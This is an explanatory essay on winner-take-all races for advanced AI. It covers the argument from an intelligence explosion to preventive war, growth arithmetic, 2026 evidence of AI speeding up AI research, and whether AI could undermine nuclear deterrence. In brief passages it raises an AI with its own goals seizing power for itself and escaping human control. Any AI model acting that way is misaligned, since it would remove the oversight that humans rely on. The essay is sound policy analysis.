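# Winner-take-all races for advanced AI, and how rumours of a breakthrough could lead to war

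## The claim and the terms it uses

A winner-take-all race for advanced AI is a contest in which nearly all the value goes to whichever company or state finishes first. Some researchers, executives and officials expect today's competition in AI to end that way. They think the first developer of a sufficiently capable system could use it to keep extending its lead until no rival could undo its economic and military supremacy. Others doubt this and worry more about governments that believe it, because a state that fears permanent subordination may neglect safety or go to war to avoid it.

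In a hypothetical case, an intelligence service tells its government, based on one source, that a laboratory in a rival country has an AI system that now does most of the laboratory's research, and that each version is designing a better successor. Satellite photographs show a large data centre and its power lines, but nobody can tell from outside whether the chips are training the system in the report or answering customers' questions. The laboratory denies the report, but it would do so whether or not the report were true. If the report is true, the government may have a few months before its rival is too strong to resist, but attacking on a false report would start a war over a threat that does not exist.

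In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), a director at the research organisation RAND, put a milder version to a US Senate subcommittee, in which the breakthrough is announced rather than rumoured. Mitre asked what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. In a video summary of the testimony, Mitre also asked for plans for a technological surprise in which China gets ahead.

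### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of frogs.

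Writers use both words loosely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, collects five papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, which let the contributors choose their own definitions. The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes AGI to mean a general engine of prediction and planning, and puts it 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, avoids relying on the term but predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller, a specialist in deterrence, includes the capacity for self-improvement in his definition of AGI. Anyone who accepts Mueller's definition and grants that AGI is near has already conceded a good part of the case for runaway progress.

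The term "superintelligence" is also vague. James Fearon, a political scientist known for work on the causes of war, calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" more of a placeholder than a definition, and thinks it more useful to ask what such a system could not do. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, just as people could hardly have conceived of viruses before modern medicine. Both points seem right. The vagueness is not evidence against superintelligence, but it makes specific claims about its military uses hard to check.

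An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress once AI does most of the work of improving AI. In ordinary research, better tools help the researchers, but the number of good researchers still limits the pace. In an intelligence explosion, the AI being improved also does the research, so each improvement speeds up the next. Superintelligence, by contrast, is a level of ability, which AI might reach slowly without any explosion. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an explosion are arguably already visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI developers. They also report a 2023 survey of AI experts in which more than half gave at least even odds that, within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, technology would be advancing over ten times faster. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas take time to pass through procurement, factories and organisations.

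First-mover advantage is any extra benefit, of any size or duration, from getting a technology before others. With a patent, for example, the first company to file gets a monopoly on its invention for a fixed term, but its competitors keep their factories, sell other products and wait for the patent to expire. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states deciding whether to race or pause, treats the winner's advantage as a number between 0 and 1. At 0 it makes no difference who finishes first, and at 1 the winner takes everything. Most technologies presumably fall somewhere in between. Being first may not even be the most important factor. Mitre told the senators that, in the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough.

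A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals if it chose to. This requires much more than being the most powerful state. After 1991 the United States was a hegemon, with the world's strongest armed forces and largest economy, yet it could not have disarmed Russia or governed China. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good, adds that the advantage is relative to its time, since weapons that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 would not do so now. It also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because a state may be able to ruin its enemies but not to rule them or stop them from ruining it in return.

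A winner-take-all race also needs a finish line, which many arms races lack. The United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear missiles against each other for four decades without either side winning, and whichever side was behind could still deter the other. A patent race has a finish line, and the runner-up may get nothing, but the winner gains power only over the market for one invention. People fear that a race for advanced AI would combine the two, with a finish line like that of a patent race and a decisive strategic advantage as the prize.

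### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Earlier writers had implied something like a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as enough of an edge, technological and otherwise, to achieve world domination. Bostrom thought that whether the leading project would get one depended mostly on how quickly AI went from human level to superintelligence. If this took days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly complete the transition before a second started it. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through the transition at the same time.

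In between, it is important to distinguish a time lead (how many months a follower is behind) from a capability gap (how much weaker its systems are at a given moment). Bostrom imagined a climb that takes one year. After nine months the AI begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, and three months later it is strongly superintelligent. A rival that started six months behind is then still three months short of the turning point. The time lead is still six months, but the capability gap has become enormous.

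The book also contained an early version of the argument about war. Bostrom wrote that a powerful state unable to acquire a foreign project might destroy it instead, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. Intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking hard for such projects in 2014, and Bostrom thought they might miss a breakthrough.

Specialists in international security were slow to take this up. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, recall that a decade ago few people believed AGI would emerge in their lifetime. Rendall and colleagues say that scholars of international relations have concentrated overwhelmingly on narrow AI, which works only in a specific domain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to connect the two literatures with *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He argued that in a rapid intelligence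 explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", even against nuclear deterrents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses those passages to set out what it calls the dominance doctrine, which holds that the leader could at some point consolidate its advantage indefinitely.

In 2025 the idea reached security studies proper. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) pointed out that the case for racing assumes a decisive military advantage, and argued that the race defeats its own purpose. In March Mitre testified, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states should deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. By September Fearon and Mueller were applying decades of scholarship on nuclear weapons and deterrence to the question, Fearon with considerable scepticism.

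"Decisive strategic advantage" has been an ambiguous term since Bostrom's book, because the advantage might belong either to the state that built the AI system or to the system itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that some key decision makers take the pursuit of such an advantage seriously, but objects that the plan may be fundamentally flawed, since an AI with its own goals could seize power for itself and leave no human winner.

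### The argument in five premises

The argument that leads from a technical forecast to a war has five premises.

1. A lead in AI can grow until it is decisive. The usual reason given is an intelligence explosion, which would turn a few months' head start into a large capability gap.
2. Rivals believe this, or give it enough weight to act on it.
3. The belief makes them race and cut safety. Each fears that the months it spends on testing will hand the prize to somebody less careful, a mechanism that several formal models describe.
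4. A state that expects to be overtaken has reason to attack first. This would be a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as opposed to a pre-emptive one, which a state makes because it thinks the enemy's own attack is imminent.
5. AI capabilities are hard to observe, so a rumour can do the work of a fact.

Brundage combines the last two in one scenario. If a state believes a rival will soon have AI that can neutralise its nuclear deterrent, it could face overwhelming pressure to strike first, even on incomplete information.

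Premises 3 to 5 rest on a much older problem, the security dilemma, which Kreps takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis's work of the 1970s. When a state builds up its strength to feel safe, its neighbours feel less safe, even if it means them no harm. They cannot be sure whether the new capability is for defence or attack, so they assume the worst and build up in turn, and the first state takes their response as proof that it was right to worry. After a few rounds, a state may expect to face a stronger enemy if it waits, and striking early can seem rational. Kreps sees this pattern between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise argue that states compete because no central authority protects them, and that they need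 no wish to dominate. AI makes the dilemma worse in two ways. First, Kreps points out that progress sits in code, data and private computing clusters, where rivals have nothing like missiles to count. Second, a decisive strategic advantage is defined by what its holder could do, so even a sincere promise of good intentions leaves that power in place.

Each premise could be false independently of the others. Premise 1 could be false because rivals stay close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over a competitor with today's systems but not over one that is only slightly behind. Katzke and Futerman add that if the technology spread gradually through economies, as the machines of the Industrial Revolution did, the leader would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. Fearon also doubts the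 premise, arguing that cities would stay vulnerable to nuclear weapons whatever AI the other side had.

Leaders might also not hold the belief in premise 2. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. Such a government would see more point in espionage than in sabotage. (President Trump, for his part, has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!")

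Belief in the prize also does not determine what a state will do. A government could be convinced that the winner takes everything and still prefer a pause, if it feared losing control of the system more than losing the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows for this by letting the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence exceed the whole value of winning. A government could also expect to be overtaken and still not attack, because its rival has nuclear weapons or because it doubts that a cyberattack would work. Some of the evidence relevant to premise 5 can be observed. Brundage notes that large clusters of AI chips require a lot of money and electricity and can be tracked, though verifying what anyone is computing on them is much harder.

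Of the five premises, only Premise 1 concerns what the technology will actually do to the balance of power. Premises 3 to 5 depend only on what people believe it will do, and authors who otherwise disagree agree on this point. Mueller, who does not expect AGI before the 2030s, holds that the actual rate of progress matters less for stability than what decision makers believe about it. Mitre told the Senate that perceptions of AGI could become as critical as the technology itself. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says it would be enough for a preventive war if the United States or China thought the other was on the verge of a breakthrough.

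So Fearon could be right about nuclear weapons, and a government that had not been persuaded could still start a war over AI. Conversely, if a lead can become decisive but nobody in power believes it, there is no panic and no preventive attack, and the first sign of trouble may be that a developer has already won.

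## Whether a lead in AI would grow into a decisive one

Premise 1 is that a developer a few months ahead in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The size of the resulting capability gap depends on how fast AI is improving and whether that improvement is speeding up.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Ordinary economic growth is roughly exponential, which means that the economy grows by a fixed percentage each year. Suppose that two developers' capabilities, expressed as a single number, both double every year, and that the leader starts at 1 and the follower at 0.8. Ten years later the scores are 1,024 and 819, and the leader is still 1.25 times as capable as the follower, just as it was at the start. The follower reaches any given level about four months after the leader.

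An intelligence explosion would have a different shape, because a more capable system would also improve by a larger percentage each year. The simplest equation with this property is x′ = x², where x is capability and x′ is the speed at which it grows. A system at 10 then has a growth rate ten times that of a system at 1. The solution is x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t), where x₀ is the starting level. With the same two starting levels as before, it gives these figures:

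| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 |

The leader's time lead stays constant while the capability gap grows from 1.25-fold to 26-fold. The follower is at 3.85 at time 0.99, and the leader passed that level at time 0.74, a quarter of a unit earlier. If the unit is a year, the lead is three months.

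The proportional growth rate can also fall over time. If x′ = √x, both developers keep improving, but after ten units of time the leader is at 36 and the follower at 34.7, so a lead of 25 percent has shrunk to less than 4 percent. Fast progress is therefore not enough for a decisive lead unless the proportional growth rate keeps rising.

The equation x′ = x² cannot hold forever, since it makes the leader infinitely capable at time 1. Suppose capability stops at a ceiling of 100. The leader gets there at time 0.99 and the follower at 1.24, about three months later. From then on they are equal, unless the leader has used those months to do something lasting, such as stopping the follower's project or taking resources the follower needs. Arguments for a decisive advantage often leave out this need for lasting action.

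Whether a lead is decisive depends on the size of the gap, not on who crosses a threshold first. As Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the United States would not gain supremacy just by reaching superintelligence a week before China. If China always stayed nearly as capable, it would probably keep its power. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt for the same reason that a state could dominate a rival that is only slightly behind. They illustrate this with numbered levels of capability, where a state might need to be at level 30 to dominate a rival at level 15.

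### Where the feedback would come from

AI could speed up its own improvement through feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production. The loops differ in how long each cycle takes and how many organisations have to take part.

In the software loop, AI systems find better ways to train AI. This lets companies build more capable or cheaper systems with the same chips, and those systems then do more research. A single company can run this loop in data centres it already has. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling in efficiency takes one and a half times as much research as the last, the doubled workforce finishes the next one in three-quarters of the time. The interval between doublings falls from 12 months to 9, and then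 to just under 7. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, the interval grows from 12 months to 18 and then 27, and progress slows.

Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would grow into a decisive one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Brundage and Werner that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. They also allow that gains in algorithmic efficiency may not face those diminishing returns, at least for a while.

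The software loop could stall in two other ways. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's account of how its researchers use AI agents, warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. If AI did 80 percent of the work instantly and people did the other 20 percent at their old speed, research would go only five times faster. The company also expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles disappear. Researchers have to test an idea on chips before they know whether it works, and a million AI researchers would still have to share the same chips.

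In the chip design loop, AI designs chips that do more calculation for the same money and electricity, and these chips then run more AI. Each turn of the loop is slow because a factory has to make the new chip, which usually takes more than a year. Companies that design and make chips also sell them to several developers, so a rival might get the better chip at the same time as the leader unless a government stops the sale.

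In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, power stations and the machines that equip them. Delaney thinks that both chip production and algorithms could still improve by many orders of magnitude. But the chip production loop needs construction sites, and no country has the whole supply chain. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes, as an example, that the United States would have to rediscover everything known to ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, before it could produce more chips alone. A technical note from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, adds that feedback between machines and output makes a large takeoff possible, but its size depends on how much people invest, how fast machines wear out, and whether land, energy or materials run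 short.

The two hardware loops would take years and involve suppliers in several countries, which would give rivals time to notice and respond. A head start of a few months would therefore probably have to grow mainly through the software loop to become decisive. The most relevant evidence is therefore how much AI research AI systems already do.

### The evidence up to late 2026

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026)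 reports that estimated success also varied widely by type of task, with 79 percent for watching training runs for problems and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

People were still choosing the direction in late summer, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote up to August. Researchers who spoke to the company for its November report criticised the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. If that continues, one of the main bottlenecks may already be easing.

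These figures measure activity, and more activity need not mean faster progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure progress directly by spending 11 weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Faster growth in computing power does not explain this acceleration, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI assistance (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

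The estimate calls for caution because it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and because most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. More importantly, a doubling of the pace would look the same whether it was the start of an intelligence explosion or a single step up to a faster steady pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human help, less than a year away. That extrapolation holds only if the pace keeps increasing, and one doubling cannot establish that it will.

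Even a one-time increase in the pace of AI progress widens the capability gap that a given delay creates. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a developer six months behind the leader trails by about 7 points. If every developer's pace doubled, the same delay would leave it about 14 points behind.

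So far, no company has held a large public lead for long. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch's index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Epoch gave it 174, when GPT-6 Astra's score stood at 169. That five-point lead is about four months of progress at the earlier pace. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

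Who is ahead also depends on the test. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of economically valuable work but called it bad at software engineering, which matters a good deal for the software loop. Models with top scores also do not yet work as well as a good employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its staff.

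The near-tie among companies is weaker evidence against premise 1 than it looks. Developers use models internally before releasing them, so two launches a week apart are little guide to who is ahead. Also, if capability follows x′ = x², the leader is less than twice as capable as the follower for the first three-quarters of the time, and the gap widens almost entirely at the end. Both those who accept premise 1 and those who doubt it would therefore expect close rivals in 2026.

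The gap between the United States and China looks much smaller in models than in computing power. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Epoch estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger, had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares two sites rather than two countries, but it suggests a gap in computing power that a few clever ideas would not close. China is not short of researchers, however. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones.

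### What closes a lead

The figures for x′ = x² assume that the two developers learn nothing from each other. In practice a follower can steal the leader's model, train on its outputs, read its research or hire its staff.

Theft is the fastest way for a rival to catch up. A training run produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take more than a few months of quick fixes. If a state can always steal the latest weights, the leader may never get far ahead.

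Suppose the follower in the earlier example steals the leader's system at time 0.9 and needs 18 days (0.05 of a year) to get it running. The follower is then 18 days behind instead of three months. At time 0.99 the leader is at 100 and the follower at about 17, so the gap is 6-fold instead of 26-fold. A theft replaces the old time lead with the time needed to put the stolen model to use, and in a fast enough explosion even that short delay matters.

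This also assumes that both sides have the same chips. Suppose the follower has so few that it improves only half as fast as the leader did at the same level of capability. Then even if both start at a capability of 1, the follower will be at about 2 when the leader reaches 100. Delaney notes that a shortage of computing power might keep China from competing with the United States even if it had the same models. In an online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argued that leaks, spying and copying happen at an ordinary human pace, and that hacking the leader would become much harder as the leader got further into an intelligence explosion.

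A follower can also distil the leader's model, which means training its own system on answers bought through the leader's normal service. This requires no break-in, but it works only if the leader sells access. A developer that kept its best system for internal use would lose revenue but keep more of its lead.

Published research spreads ideas even when the details stay secret. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, it included a graph of performance against computing power. Forethought argues that this graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Companies have become more careful since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found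 most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

Researchers who change employers take with them knowledge of which approaches failed, and that may save a rival months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that talent still moves between leading laboratories and countries, and that many frontier models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. They take this as a sign that no full race is under way. If they are right, a real race would begin by restricting some of the movement of people and models that now helps followers keep up, and catching up may become harder than it is in 2026.

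Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two further reasons to doubt that a lead would become decisive. A state that is falling behind might stop the lead from growing by sabotaging or attacking the leader's project. An intelligence explosion would widen the lead, but it would also make the AI more likely to escape human control, which lowers the chance that any government benefits. They do not call any of their arguments conclusive, and they lower the expected benefit of racing only modestly. That seems about right, since better security could block theft and a leader could keep control of its AI. But a lead would become decisive only if the growth rate kept rising while the leader shut out its rivals and stayed in control of its own systems.

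### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone, by producing far more than everyone else. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) cites the Industrial Revolution as the precedent. Most economies had grown at similarly slow rates before then, but industrialising countries pulled ahead.

Take a country with 25 percent of world output whose economy grows 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grows 3 percent. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at 1 to 3 and rises by a factor of 1.3 ÷ 1.03, or about 1.26, each year. To reach half of world output the ratio has to triple, which takes about 4.7 years. To reach 90 percent it has to rise 27-fold, which takes about 14 years. The result is very sensitive to the first growth rate:

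| Leader's growth per year | Years to half of world output | Years to 90 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 percent | 4.7 | 14 |
| 10 percent | 17 | 50 |
| 6.8 percent | 30 | 91 |

The last row comes from a RAND growth model for 2025 to 2045, in which embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. At that rate the leader's relative rise would take generations, and its rivals would have plenty of time to adjust. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* shows how little agreement there is about these rates. In the sceptical forecasts it collects, the world is barely different from today's. Forethought concedes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. It thinks they may be wrong, because AGI and robots would let a country turn output into more labour, which would produce more output.

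The second assumption, that everyone else stays at 3 percent, seems even more doubtful. If the rest of the world adopted the same technology after three years and also began growing at 30 percent, the leader's share would stop rising at about 40 percent. To reach 90 percent, the leader would have to keep the technology from the rest of the world for 14 years. But adoption can be slow. Coefficient Giving compares the leading economy to a cyclist who reaches a downhill stretch first and gets further ahead in distance, even though the gap in time stays the same. In its central scenario, late adoption leaves average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they would have been with no lag.

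Forethought itself argues that growth after AGI would be faster than exponential. Its argument uses the hyperbolic equation from the example of the two developers, with national output in place of capability, so the largest economy grows fastest and ends up with nearly all of the world's output. But if the leading country has only a quarter of the world's output and the others trade freely with one another, they form an economy three times as large and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of the world's output before it can outgrow the rest combined.

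A lead in AI might let one country produce most of the world's output. According to Forethought, Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (Multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight turns 1:3 into 8:3, or about 73 percent of the total. The factor can't apply to the share itself, because eight times 25 percent is more than 100 percent.) A bloc could start from a higher share, since the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

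Cutting off trade would hurt at first, since no country makes everything it needs. Forethought imagines that every country's output might fall to a third of its previous level. But if the economy were doubling every year or faster, the leader would make up the loss quickly, and being able to stop trading might get it terms so favourable that it never had to stop. Members of a dominant bloc might also hesitate to cut off other countries, since the bloc could later split and leave some of them behind too. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could forbid a split.

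The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that technology spreads. American AI companies would compete to sell their systems abroad, because the systems would be worth most when combined with other countries' workers, factories and raw materials. Workers in a German factory might use an American system to build better robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make Americans richer. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. The most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to leave authoritarian countries behind.

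Historical evidence gives the sceptics some support. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, and Allan Dafoe examined earlier general-purpose technologies, which find uses throughout an economy. They concluded, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, that a country is rather unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, which better software does not build by itself. The argument is strongest if robotics keeps progressing slowly. It would be much weaker if AI learned to run and expand factories with little human labour, since earlier general-purpose technologies still needed people to install and operate them.

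Forethought considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could turn a lead in AI into a decisive one. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion worth. If it started with $1 trillion of self-replicating factories and robots, it would have to double them nine times, to $512 trillion, before a rival caught up in AI. If it had nine months, it would need one doubling a month, but Forethought estimates about one doubling a year just after AGI. Forethought has since added that AI at the end of a software explosion might manage much faster rates. The government would also have to let a private firm acquire the industrial base of a superpower.

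If growth eventually reached the limits of technology, followers would catch up. Forethought suggests that a leader could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If a country had 90 percent of world output when it became possible to collect the rest of that energy, it might keep its 90 percent share permanently. It is unclear whether it could take a larger share, because other countries would see what was happening and have good reason to resist.

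Even a very large share of output does not guarantee control over other countries. The American economy is already hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, but the United States still cannot dictate to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, looks at how the American and Chinese governments might both gain and lose power and influence as AGI develops.

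## Whether advanced AI could defeat a nuclear-armed state

An advantage in AI is not decisive while the losing side can still destroy the winner's cities. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that before 1945 a country like North Korea, with 7 percent of the US population, would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless it was allied with another major power. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it fairly safe from invasion, however many more warheads, tanks and soldiers the United States has.

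Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. To explain its effect, Fearon compares a conventional war between major powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so caring more about the issue matters at least as much as having the better army.

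An AI leader could escape this auction only by removing its rival's ability to launch a successful nuclear strike. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, discussed how it might do so in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. The leader could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival launched. Mitre and Predd's list of the security problems posed by AGI includes a vaguer possibility, the sudden appearance of decisive "wonder weapons".

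### Finding and destroying the weapons

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar is little use against them because seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the ocean distorts it and adds noise. Navies also design propellers, hulls and machinery to be as quiet as possible. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another.

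AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, satellites and underwater drones. But a navy can mislead such a system cheaply, for example by playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon draws on, argues that combining so much data may be intractable for any computer. Geist also thinks AI could make military deception more effective. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* gives his phrase for this, a "fog of war machine".

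Missile launchers that move by road look more vulnerable. Winter-Levy regards finding them as a classic problem of recognising patterns in large amounts of data, which suits AI. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. The defender can respond with mostly low-tech measures: netting over roads, dummy launchers, moving at night or under cloud, and faster vehicles. On open ground, a launcher that drives twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large by the time a missile arrives.

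Suppose that a state has 600 warheads (an illustrative figure) and that a first strike destroys 95 percent of them. Even such a successful strike would leave 30 warheads, enough to destroy many of the attacker's largest cities. A strike that destroyed 99 percent would leave six. If each warhead's survival were independent of the others', the attacker would need a 99.88 percent chance of destroying each one to have even odds of destroying all 600.

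In practice, many warheads share a hiding place. Suppose instead that the 600 warheads are on six submarines, 100 on each, and that the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each submarine. The average number of surviving warheads is still 30, but the attacker now has about a 74 percent chance of destroying all the warheads and a 26 percent chance of leaving at least 100. A small force in a few hiding places is therefore much more vulnerable to a lucky strike than a dispersed one, which is a good reason to keep some warheads on land and in the air as well.

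Fearon's main objection is that nobody could know these percentages in advance. A disarming strike depends on thousands of sensors, missiles, pieces of software and people, nearly all of which have to work as planned at about the same time. A national air traffic system is also very complex, but its operators run it every day and repair whatever fails, whereas nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the enemy's real submarines, commanders and decoys. AI could run better simulations, but they would rest on assumptions about the things the attacker does not know, and it would be hard to tell whether the forecasts had improved or were badly misleading.

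Lalwani asked Rodriguez to imagine telling the American president that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe this, and then whether to launch hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons because of it.

Pimpale (2026) is more worried in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, and thinks that a large lead in AI could undermine mutual assured destruction, the near-certainty that a nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation. Military planners have long considered disarming strikes, and a successful one could start and end a war between great powers within hours. The arithmetic above also leaves out the possibility that a government with 30 warheads left would not fire them, because the attacker could still destroy whatever remained of its country. But the attacker would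 risk its own cities by relying on restraint from a government it had just attacked with nuclear weapons.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence is easier if a first strike has already destroyed most of the arsenal. The table shows the chance that at least one warhead gets through, assuming the defence stops or misses each one independently.

| Share of warheads the defence stops | At least one of 600 gets through | At least one of 30 gets through |
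| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 percent | over 99.9 percent | 96 percent |
| 99 percent | 99.8 percent | 26 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 45 percent | 3 percent |

So a disarming strike and a missile shield that would each fail alone might succeed together, which supports those who expect AI to undermine deterrence. In practice, interceptions would not be independent, since a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool others. For the same average share of warheads stopped, this makes a perfect defence more likely than the table shows, but when the defence fails, many warheads may get through at once.

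The defence would also have to keep up with an enemy who is trying to get round it. Fearon's examples are missiles that change course unpredictably, weapons that travel partly in orbit, and large numbers of decoys. Random choices are especially useful to the attacker. However intelligent an AI is, it can't predict a coin that a general tosses in private, because it doesn't have the detailed information about the toss that it would need.

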